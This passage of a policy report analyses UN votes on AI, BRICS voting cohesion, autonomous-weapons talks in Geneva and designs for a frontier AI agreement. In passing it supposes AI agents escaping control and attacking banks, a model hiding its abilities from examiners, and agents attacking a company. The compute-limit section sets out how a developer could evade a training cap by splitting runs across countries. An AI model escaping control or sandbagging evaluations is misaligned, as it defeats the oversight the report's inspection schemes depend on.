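Developing countries also did not support the resolution as a bloc. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted yes but are not in the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the yes votes came from the Group, which has more than 130 members. More than 50 members abstained, voted no or did not vote. The committee also approved a resolution on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, and at least 55 of the states that voted for it did not vote for the AI resolution.

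### Why supporters of the UN disagreed

Hostility to Russia explains part of the result. All four co-authors sided with Russia in February 2026, when only 12 states voted against a General Assembly resolution on peace in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026). China, India and Brazil abstained. But loyalty to Russia cannot explain most of the 79 yes votes, because so few states backed it over Ukraine.

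Western governments also do not automatically reject a text because of its connections. The committee approved a resolution on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to 3, although the United States objected to its references to meetings in Tehran.

Chumakov blamed the draft's content, saying that some states did not want to prioritize help for developing countries or express concern about technology being concentrated in a few companies and countries. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) also reports his complaint that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions, above all on sharing technology. His explanation best fits the United States, which objected that the draft did not treat technologies equally, probably because of the passages on open source. The United States also opposes the wider project of global AI governance. In September its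 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

The explanation fits Europe less well. A year earlier, the same committee voted on a resolution about digital technology and sustainable development. According to the United Nations voting record, only Argentina and the United States opposed it, and only Israel abstained. European governments had no general objection to texts on digital development, so they must have objected to something else about the Russian draft.

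Fear of duplication best explains the split among states that support the UN bodies. The European Union, Canada and Mexico all raised concerns about the new bodies' mandates or the process, although Mexico still voted yes. Only governments negotiate a committee resolution. If they used one to review the Panel and the Dialogue every year, diplomats could bargain over which of the scientists' findings to repeat, and a warning about loss of control might disappear, as it did from the summit declarations. Russia, which wants states to answer to no outside authority on AI, has less reason to mind such bargaining. Annual reviews would also give small delegations one more negotiation to follow.

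Many poorer countries faced an awkward choice. The draft included language on technology transfer, which resolution 79/325 had not delivered, but no fund to pay for it. Zambia wanted the more modest and concrete help of money to send its people to the next meeting, and abstained.

The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026. Governments can change their votes between the two stages, but if all 79 supporters voted yes again, at least 22 of the 47 abstaining states would have to vote no to defeat it. Delay is a more common risk. In December 2025, procedural disputes held up the committees' texts and forced the Assembly to postpone some of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

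## United Nations votes on military AI, and how often BRICS members vote together

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI. Russia voted against all three, and no other BRICS member voted against any of them. These resolutions are a better test of BRICS unity than Russia's November 2026 draft on civilian AI, because UN records show nearly every BRICS member's vote on them.

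The votes are also relevant to frontier AI safety because they concern whether humans keep control of AI systems that could kill many people. BRICS leaders avoided that question in Rio by limiting their AI statement to civilian uses.

Drafts on disarmament start in the First Committee, which votes on them in October or November, some weeks before the full Assembly does.

### What the three resolutions ask for

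The totals in the table come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | Subject | Yes–no–abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/23 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Keep human control and oversight of the systems |
| 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Finish drafting the elements of an international instrument, with a view to negotiations |
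| 80/58 | Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | Hold informal exchanges between governments in Geneva |

Mexico sponsored the nuclear resolution. It covers command, control and communications systems, which are the satellites, radars, computers and radio links that a government uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. In September 1983 one such system gave a warning of American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false, which nobody could have done if software had passed the warning straight to a launch system.

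The danger remains even if a president makes the final decision. An AI system might misread satellite data and convincingly show an attack that isn't happening, and the president might then have six minutes to respond. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), governments warned that AI could shorten the time for a decision, and that malfunctions, intrusions and "hallucinations" could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

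This is much closer to frontier AI safety than anything BRICS has agreed to. Governments said that a technical failure of AI could lead to catastrophe, and they demanded human control to prevent this. But they were worried about officers who hand a decision to a machine or trust its mistaken output, and did not discuss AI systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off.

The second resolution deals with autonomous weapons. Its preamble affirms that international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies to them. The third resolution covers every other military use of AI, such as analysing intelligence or planning supplies.

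### How each member voted

The columns on nuclear command and military AI use the First Committee's roll calls, which appear in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The column on autonomous weapons uses the Assembly's list of states that voted no or abstained, so "yes or absent" means that a country did neither.

| Country | Nuclear command | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
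|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No |
| India | Abstained | Yes or absent | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes |
| Egypt | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| UAE | Yes | Yes or absent | Did not vote |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes or absent | Yes |
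| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |

Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Indonesia are the most consistent group. Brazil and Indonesia also co-sponsored the resolutions on nuclear command and military AI, which is better evidence of support than a yes vote. Both had warned the Security Council about AI in nuclear systems a few weeks earlier, so their speeches match their votes.

The votes on the three resolutions did not split between BRICS and the West. Russia opposed all three, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Iran and Saudi Arabia, long-standing rivals, voted the same way on each.

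India's position on autonomous weapons has softened. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution on them in 2023 but neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained. At most, India has accepted that the talks should continue, and it has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

In 2023, Egypt's delegate explained the country's support by telling the First Committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Russia, by contrast, wants to leave such limits to each state.

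Delegates also voted separately on parts of the military AI resolution, and these votes show disagreements that do not appear in the final vote. One paragraph of the preamble concerns human judgement and control over the use of force. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia and South Africa voted for it, Russia and Iran voted against it, and Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia abstained. The UAE did not vote.

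Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it had voted a week earlier for human control of them. It does have large drone and missile forces, which the second paragraph could cover. Governments find it easier to demand human control of other countries' weapons than of their own. China and India are partial exceptions, since both have advanced militaries and voted for the paragraph, though it places no specific duty on them.

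### Why no nuclear power voted yes

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none of them voted for the nuclear resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. All eight BRICS members without nuclear weapons voted yes, so support within BRICS divided exactly by whether a member has them.

The rest of the UN divided the same way. Most countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including Germany, Poland, Japan and South Korea, abstained. They probably did not want to criticise an ally's arsenal or vote against human control.

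The nuclear powers had several likely reasons to object. Governments keep the details of their command systems secret because an enemy could use them to attack or jam the systems. But the resolution urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems will stay under human oversight and never start a nuclear launch by themselves. It also presents the complete elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position that most of the nine nuclear states resist in practice.

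Opposition to human control itself is a poor explanation for these votes. When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, China and the United States both affirmed that people should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The resolution takes note of that statement, but when it came to a vote a year later, one of the two countries abstained and the other voted against it.

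Their 2024 statement is narrower, covering the decision to launch, whereas the Assembly demanded human control over the whole chain of command and communications. Under the statement alone, AI could sort radar signals or recommend targets as long as a person approved the launch. China could therefore support the statement and still have doubts about the Assembly's demand.

But the difference in scope can't explain every vote. France and Britain both voted no, even though they have promised human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision, which is nearly as broad as the Assembly's demand. They may have been willing to set such a rule for themselves but not to accept it from a majority made up of states without nuclear weapons.

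The First Committee also voted separately on the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. BRICS members split as they had on the full text, with eight in favour, China and India abstaining and Russia against. The paragraph did not require states to disclose secrets or restrict weapons, so Russia's vote suggests that it did not want the Assembly to take up the issue at all.

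The eight members that voted yes give up almost nothing by supporting the resolution. Ethiopia, for example, has no nuclear command system to change, and it would suffer from the collapse of trade and harvests after a nuclear war between other countries. Its vote is good evidence that it wants nuclear powers to accept limits, but weak evidence that it would accept comparable limits itself.

### Measuring agreement

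Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, three scholars of voting in parliaments, developed a measure called the agreement index to study party groups in the European Parliament. It shows how alike the members of a group vote. Let Y, N and A be the numbers of yes votes, no votes and abstentions, T their total, and M the largest of the three. The index is then:

(M − (T − M)/2) / T

The formula takes the number of members in the largest voting group (M) and subtracts half the number of remaining members. If all members vote the same way, M equals the total (T) and the index is 1. If they split evenly three ways, M is a third of T, and half of the remaining two thirds is also a third, so the index is 0.

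Eight BRICS members voted yes on nuclear command, one voted no, and two abstained. T is 11 and M is 8, so three members fall outside the largest camp. Subtracting half of 3 from 8 leaves 6.5, and dividing that by 11 gives 0.59.

For all states that voted in the Assembly, T is 171 and M is 118. Subtracting half of the other 53 votes, or 26.5, from M leaves 91.5, and dividing that by T gives 0.54.

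The table assumes that members voted the same way on nuclear command in the Assembly as in the committee. For the other two resolutions, it assumes that members not listed as opposing or abstaining voted yes. The row on human judgement uses the actual committee vote.

| Vote | BRICS yes–no–abstained | BRICS index | Index for all voting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | 8–1–2 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
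| Autonomous weapons | 7–1–3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Military AI | 8–1–2 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Paragraph on human judgement | 6–2–2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

BRICS was much more divided than the UN as a whole on autonomous weapons and military AI. Its voting agreement score was slightly higher than the UN's on nuclear command, but the gap of 0.05 is too small to matter, since one more abstention by a BRICS member would have lowered the bloc's score to 0.45.

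The two groups scored similarly on nuclear command because the rest of the UN was also divided. On the other resolutions, few states worldwide opposed or abstained, but three or four of them were BRICS members. A group that includes Russia, China and Iran will tend to look divided on any text about weapons.

#### Partners and the Group of 77

The ten BRICS partner countries agreed more than the members did. On the nuclear command resolution, nine voted yes and Belarus abstained, giving an agreement index of 0.85. On the military AI resolution, eight voted yes and Belarus abstained, giving an index of 0.83. Bolivia had co-sponsored the military AI resolution but did not vote on it.

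The wider Global South was also fairly united. About a hundred members of the Group of 77 voted for the nuclear resolution in the committee, while three voted against and seven abstained. That gives an index of about 0.86, excluding China.

A majority of developing countries can therefore take a clear common position on human control of a catastrophic technology. BRICS is a poor guide to that position because it includes three nuclear powers. If BRICS leaders had tried to include that position in a joint declaration, Russia could have blocked it.

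### How far to trust the figures

Because BRICS has only eleven voters, each member that leaves the majority lowers the BRICS index by about 0.14, compared with less than 0.01 in a vote of 177 states. The index is therefore useful for spotting large gaps, such as 0.45 versus 0.89, but not for ranking votes with close scores.

Absences are a second problem. The UAE did not vote on the military AI resolution in the committee, and leaving it out lowers the BRICS index from 0.59 to 0.55. If India was absent from the Assembly's vote on autonomous weapons, the index for that vote falls from 0.45 to 0.40. Bolivia missed the vote on a text it had co-sponsored, so an absence does not necessarily mean opposition or indifference.

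Saudi Arabia's unclear membership makes a larger difference. The table shows how the index changes without it, under the same assumptions as before.

| Vote | With Saudi Arabia | Without Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Military AI | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Without Saudi Arabia, BRICS looks equally divided on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. Whether or not Saudi Arabia is included, BRICS is still much more divided than the UN as a whole on autonomous weapons and military AI.

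The formula also treats an abstention and a no vote as equally far from a yes, though diplomats do not. China's abstention on autonomous weapons left a later agreement possible, while Russia's no vote signalled that it wanted the process to stop. The index would be the same if China had voted no and Russia had abstained.

Finally, recorded votes are a biased sample, because delegates usually ask for one only when somebody objects. The First Committee adopted 14 of its 63 drafts in 2025 without a vote, and the Assembly also adopted its three main resolutions on civilian AI without one. BRICS members might look more united if the UN recorded every decision. Comparing them with all other states on the same texts reduces this problem, because both groups face the same disputes.

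### The votes of 2026

In February 2026, by contrast, every BRICS member that voted on the appointments to the UN's expert panel supported them. These members therefore score 1, compared with 0.95 for all voting states. Supporting the appointments was easy for most of them, since nine of the ten full members had a national on the list.

Russia's draft on civilian AI divided the UN far more than any of the three military texts. The official count of 79 for, 57 against and 47 abstaining gives an index of 0.15 for all voting states, or 0.17 with the lower number of abstentions that Kommersant reported. There is no sound basis for a BRICS figure without the other members' votes.

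No other BRICS member co-authored Russia's text on civilian AI. Brazil and Indonesia also co-sponsored texts on military AI that Russia opposed, even though all three countries belong to BRICS.

The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports seven more yes votes than in 2025. Support has been stable for several years. The group's *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* records 3 votes against and 13 abstentions in 2024, and its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records 5 against and 8 abstentions in 2025.

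Yes votes fell from 161 to 156 in 2025, but eight fewer states voted, and the share voting yes rose slightly, from 91% to 92%. The increase to 163 may also be partly due to attendance. Vote totals cannot show whether China or Iran changed its position.

### Russia's veto in Geneva

A large majority in the General Assembly cannot start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Governments discuss these weapons there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block negotiations.

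In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked an expert group on autonomous weapons to draft the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later more than 70 countries held that view.

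The experts also settled an old dispute over how to define lethal autonomous weapons. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text on 5 September 2026, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments need a definition before they can ban or restrict these weapons. Depending on how broad it is, a definition might include missile defences that navies have used for decades or exclude every weapon that armies plan to build.

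In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it. Two of these were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. Both describe a loss of human control over a weapon. But few armies would want a weapon they could never stop, so China could support banning the use of such systems without giving up much that its own forces need.

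The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Halfway through the week, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

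Those 98 countries did not get the negotiations they wanted. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. On 21 November, governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they are to develop the rules by 2028.

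The change of verb matters in practice because governments normally negotiate a treaty in order to sign it, but they can elaborate a document before agreeing on what kind of document it is. The document could become a binding protocol to the convention, but only if every member agrees at a later meeting. That gives another chance to block it to both Russia and the United States, which *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also describes as reluctant.

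| BRICS member | Position on rules for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Ready to negotiate; led the joint statement of 42 countries |
| Egypt | Has called for a binding ban |
| China | Supports banning the use of weapons that fit a narrow definition |
| India | Considers a binding treaty premature |
| Russia | Considers existing law sufficient; blocked negotiations |

These views are too far apart for BRICS to agree on a common position in Geneva. Most of the states that worked with Brazil to start negotiations were from outside the group, and the strongest obstacle was a fellow BRICS member.

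Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as countries did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have many members, but Russia, China, India and the United States have joined neither. The countries with the largest armies might likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that Brazil and Egypt wrote with European governments.

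### The REAIM summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. These two countries later sponsored the general UN resolution on military AI. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

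Support has declined since the first summits. About sixty countries endorsed the documents from The Hague and Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 that came to A Coruña endorsed its declaration. The United States and China attended but did not endorse it. The organisers left Russia out of the first two meetings because of its invasion of Ukraine, so the fact that it did not endorse those documents is not evidence of its views on AI.

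China endorsed the 2023 document but not the 2024 one, which included a passage on keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi made much the same commitment with Biden. China evidently accepted the idea but preferred to announce it with its main rival rather than sign a text from a summit hosted by an American ally.

The UN vote on military AI supports this interpretation. In 2025, China voted for a resolution from the first two REAIM hosts, even though it had rejected the document from the second summit. At the UN, China could help shape later talks as one of 193 members. The resolution was also easier to accept because it called for further discussion in Geneva, while the summit documents set out principles for how militaries should use AI.

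India attended the summits in The Hague and Seoul without endorsing either document, but it also voted for the UN resolution. Both countries seem to care about the venue and the wording at least as much as the principle that people should control military AI.

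## What these positions mean for an international agreement on frontier AI

The United States and China could agree to limit frontier AI without asking any other government, but enforcing the limits alone would be harder because their companies also train and sell models abroad. Developing countries therefore matter to an agreement, though not all for the same reason.

### What an agreement would need from each country

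| Role | Countries | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | China | Limits on its own companies, and proof that they comply |
| Hosts of data centres | UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand | Records of who rents large numbers of chips, and entry for inspectors |
| Users, markets and UN votes | Brazil, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and most of the Group of 77 | Refusal to buy untested models, and votes for common rules |
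| Possible spoiler | Russia | No use of its veto, and no shelter for banned projects |

India is also one of the largest markets for AI, which gives it a second way to help or obstruct an agreement. China's consent matters most, because American companies would resist a limit that left Alibaba and DeepSeek free to overtake them.

Russia's power to spoil an agreement depends on whether adopting it requires consensus. In Geneva, where governments decide by consensus, Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of a text on autonomous weapons. It cannot stop other states from signing an agreement without it. Russia also has so few advanced chips that it would be a poor place to carry out a banned training run, unless China began supplying it with chips.

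### A US–China agreement

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. No second round followed for two years. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

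China's commerce ministry announced the first round in September, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, both governments announced a channel for doing so. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would count. For example, if a Chinese agent escaped and attacked an American bank, Beijing might not have to warn anyone until it knew whose agent it was.

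The US and Chinese accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House reported that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the term "AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even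 as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

So far the talks have produced a way to report accidents but no limit on what a company may build. Some experts prefer not to set such limits. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University hopes the two countries will develop a shared understanding of "bottom lines". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and said China agreed.

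Developing countries fear that the two powers will set the rules and then exclude them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Pakistan also backed calls to pace frontier AI, provided that pacing did not become "a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. It therefore accepts a limit in principle but objects to one that would restrict only latecomers. Governments like Pakistan's would probably ask the two powers to protect access to open-weight models. They could also ask to receive the incident warnings, since an escaped agent could attack a bank in Karachi as easily as one in either power's territory.

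A deal could fail because the United States has less to offer than it once did. American officials might hope to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, but MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) found that Beijing was in less of a hurry to escape US chip controls. Bessent also complained that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy. However, Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. Both reports could be right if China wants the newest chips and has little interest in older ones.

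### A UN treaty or a set of red lines

In September 2026, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Guatemala has suggested specific red lines. The campaign for red lines wants governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, but with weeks left, no agreement is close.

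Developing countries have enough votes in the General Assembly to adopt a treaty text over the objections of the leading AI powers. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States would normally need the support of two thirds of the Senate to join. Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined it. A treaty on frontier AI could likewise be adopted without the leading AI powers joining.

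If the negotiators worked by consensus instead, Russia or the United States could weaken the text until it required nothing. The Group of 77 would also want the treaty to include its usual priorities, money for capacity-building and an equal vote in the body that ran it. Rich countries refused to create a fund in 2025 and might refuse again.

States are more likely to agree on a narrow red line. The ban Dario Amodei suggested on using AI to make biological weapons would add to a prohibition that nearly every state already accepts, and it would not slow economic growth in Brazil or Kenya. Amodei wanted governments to then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission would be harder to write, because governments would first have to agree on a test for that ability and on who may run the test.

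### A club that controls chips

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, proposes a club of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting their safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify whether each country enforces minimum standards. Members would restrict trade in AI and chips with countries that failed certification.

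An agreement among the countries that supply advanced chips would need the consent of fewer governments than a UN treaty. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the designs, factories and machines used to make these chips. India and the UAE already belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, and the November 2026 export rule requires data centres to check certain customers. But the United States has mainly rewarded loyalty so far. The UAE gained licence-free access to chips after it helped against Iran, not after it proved that models trained in Abu Dhabi were safe.

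To turn these arrangements into a safety agreement, members would have to make testing a condition of buying chips and hold American companies to the same testing requirement. India and the Gulf states would ask for a vote on the conditions and a guarantee that a later US president could not change them abruptly. Non-member states would see the agreement as another case of what Jiang calls a "regulatory circle" led by rich countries.

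China is the biggest weakness of this design. It is building its own chip industry, and exclusion gives it more reason to hurry. If Huawei could one day supply good chips to Indonesia without conditions, the club would lose much of its leverage.

### Technical cooperation through safety institutes

Singapore is the best example of a government that favours this approach. It brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that countries must learn to audit models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". *Bridging the international AI governance divide* calls for more institutes in the Global South.

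Cooperation on testing can begin with two laboratories and a budget, without parliamentary ratification. Members of the existing network of AI safety institutes already run joint tests. Brazil or South Africa would ask for membership, money for staff and early access to models, and could offer tests in Portuguese or Zulu. India would want the kind of access it sought in the Glasswing talks.

An institute in Pretoria might show that a model hides its abilities from examiners, but it has no authority to stop the model's release. The developer could also refuse to submit its next model. These institutes can help governments write a limit and check compliance, but some other authority has to impose it.

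### How a limit on training compute would work

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without approval from an international body. California uses the same figure to define a frontier model. A developer then rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the Malaysian state of Johor.

Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Training uses perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The whole cluster therefore does 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and would reach the limit in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. The developer tells the data centre that its run will last 100 days and use about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is legal.

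The data centre would report the customer's name, the number of chips and the planned length of the run to Malaysia. Much of this would be easy because the American export rule already requires data centres to look for Chinese customers who rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A customer with that few chips would need more than ten years to reach the limit. Malaysia would have to extend these checks to every large customer, including American ones.

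**Inspection.** Inspectors then have to confirm the report. They could count the chips and compare the electricity bill with the declared work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model's parameters, and the developer would keep a log of the training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether they got the same result.

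Malaysia would need people who could do this without leaking the developer's secrets, and such people are rare even in rich countries. An international team could do the work, but the host government would have to let it in. The BRICS statement from Rio supports each country's right to set AI rules within its own jurisdiction, so a reluctant government could cite it to refuse entry. In 2004 Brazil, a member of the nuclear treaty, hid parts of its uranium centrifuges from inspectors to protect commercial secrets. Brazil and the inspectors eventually agreed on a partial view, and data centre inspections might need a similar compromise.

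The developer could breach the limit by copying its partly trained model to a cluster of the same size in Saudi Arabia after 100 days and training it there for another 50. The total would be about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, although the training in each country would be lawful on its own. Only a body that received reports on both runs could detect the breach. If Saudi Arabia had adopted its proposed hub law, inspectors might also need a foreign state's permission.

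Saudi Arabia could cut off the developer's electricity, but the developer might already have moved the model elsewhere. The developer's own government would then have to order the model deleted. If that government were the United States or China, it could refuse and veto any sanctions in the UN Security Council. Chip suppliers could punish Saudi Arabia by stopping sales, but this would hurt hospitals and universities there that had done nothing wrong. A fairer rule would cut off the developer's chip supply everywhere and spare a host country that had reported honestly.

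A start-up in São Paulo might download an open-weight Chinese model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and add 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. If the limit on training compute counts both, the start-up would need approval. If it counts only the new training, a large developer could evade the limit by passing a model through several small companies. Governments would also have to decide whether a developer may publish a model that exceeds the limit, since inspectors cannot control the copies once it is published.

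Supporters of open models have a safety argument of their own. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team when OpenAI's agents attacked the company. The team defended itself with an open Chinese model. A workable rule might exempt smaller open models and require tests before anyone publishes a larger one.

Malaysia would want something in return. If the agreement reserved 2% of the Johor cluster for public use, local researchers would have 400 chips. In a year these could do about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a twentieth of the limit but enough to train OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 sixteen times. The agreement could also guarantee access to approved models at a fixed price and rule out cutting a country off over an unrelated dispute. Training Malaysians as inspectors would help with enforcement and capacity-building.

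The limit would also have to fall over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the compute, which the Johor cluster could supply in 18 days. The limit now affects almost nobody in the Global South, but lowering it to keep up with this progress would begin to restrict universities and companies there. Their governments would be most likely to object at that point.

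### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known precedent for such an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

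Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways. Few countries can make them, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of power. Developing countries also want the civilian technology much more than the dangerous version.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would, however. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI model may design a vaccine or a virus. A thief can also copy a model in hours, which is impossible with uranium.

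The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims mainly to keep bombs from spreading to more countries, but loss of control over AI is most likely to begin in a laboratory that already leads the field. An agreement that restricted latecomers and trusted the leaders would miss most of the risk. The leaders do have one reason to accept limits that does not apply to nuclear powers, because an AI system that escapes control also threatens its developer's country, while a bomb in storage protects its owner.

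Many developing countries think the nuclear bargain has not been kept. The United States and Russia have greatly reduced their arsenals since the Cold War, but each still has more than 5,000 warheads. Their last arms control treaty expired in February 2026 (Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the two countries' presidents met Xi in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no talks on reducing weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that major nuclear states opposed the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command to avoid commitments that might constrain them later.

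Some countries have more specific complaints about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely as part of a package that included work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The zone still doesn't exist, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in protest. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined. India never joined, yet in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on trade with countries that refuse full inspections, so governments that had followed the rules could reasonably question what they had gained.

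In June 2025, the United States and Israel, which is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. The agency's board had just found Iran in breach of its obligations, but the attacks still gave other governments a reason to worry about handing over lists of sensitive sites. Gulf states might have the same worry about disclosing their data centres, which Iran has already attacked.

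A frontier AI agreement would need to avoid repeating these failures. Developing countries could insist that the leading AI states accept inspection first and provide chips or access to models on fixed dates. If those states missed a date, the developing countries' duties could lapse. This would make the agreement less stable, but it would give developing countries a way to enforce the promise.

### Coalitions of middle powers

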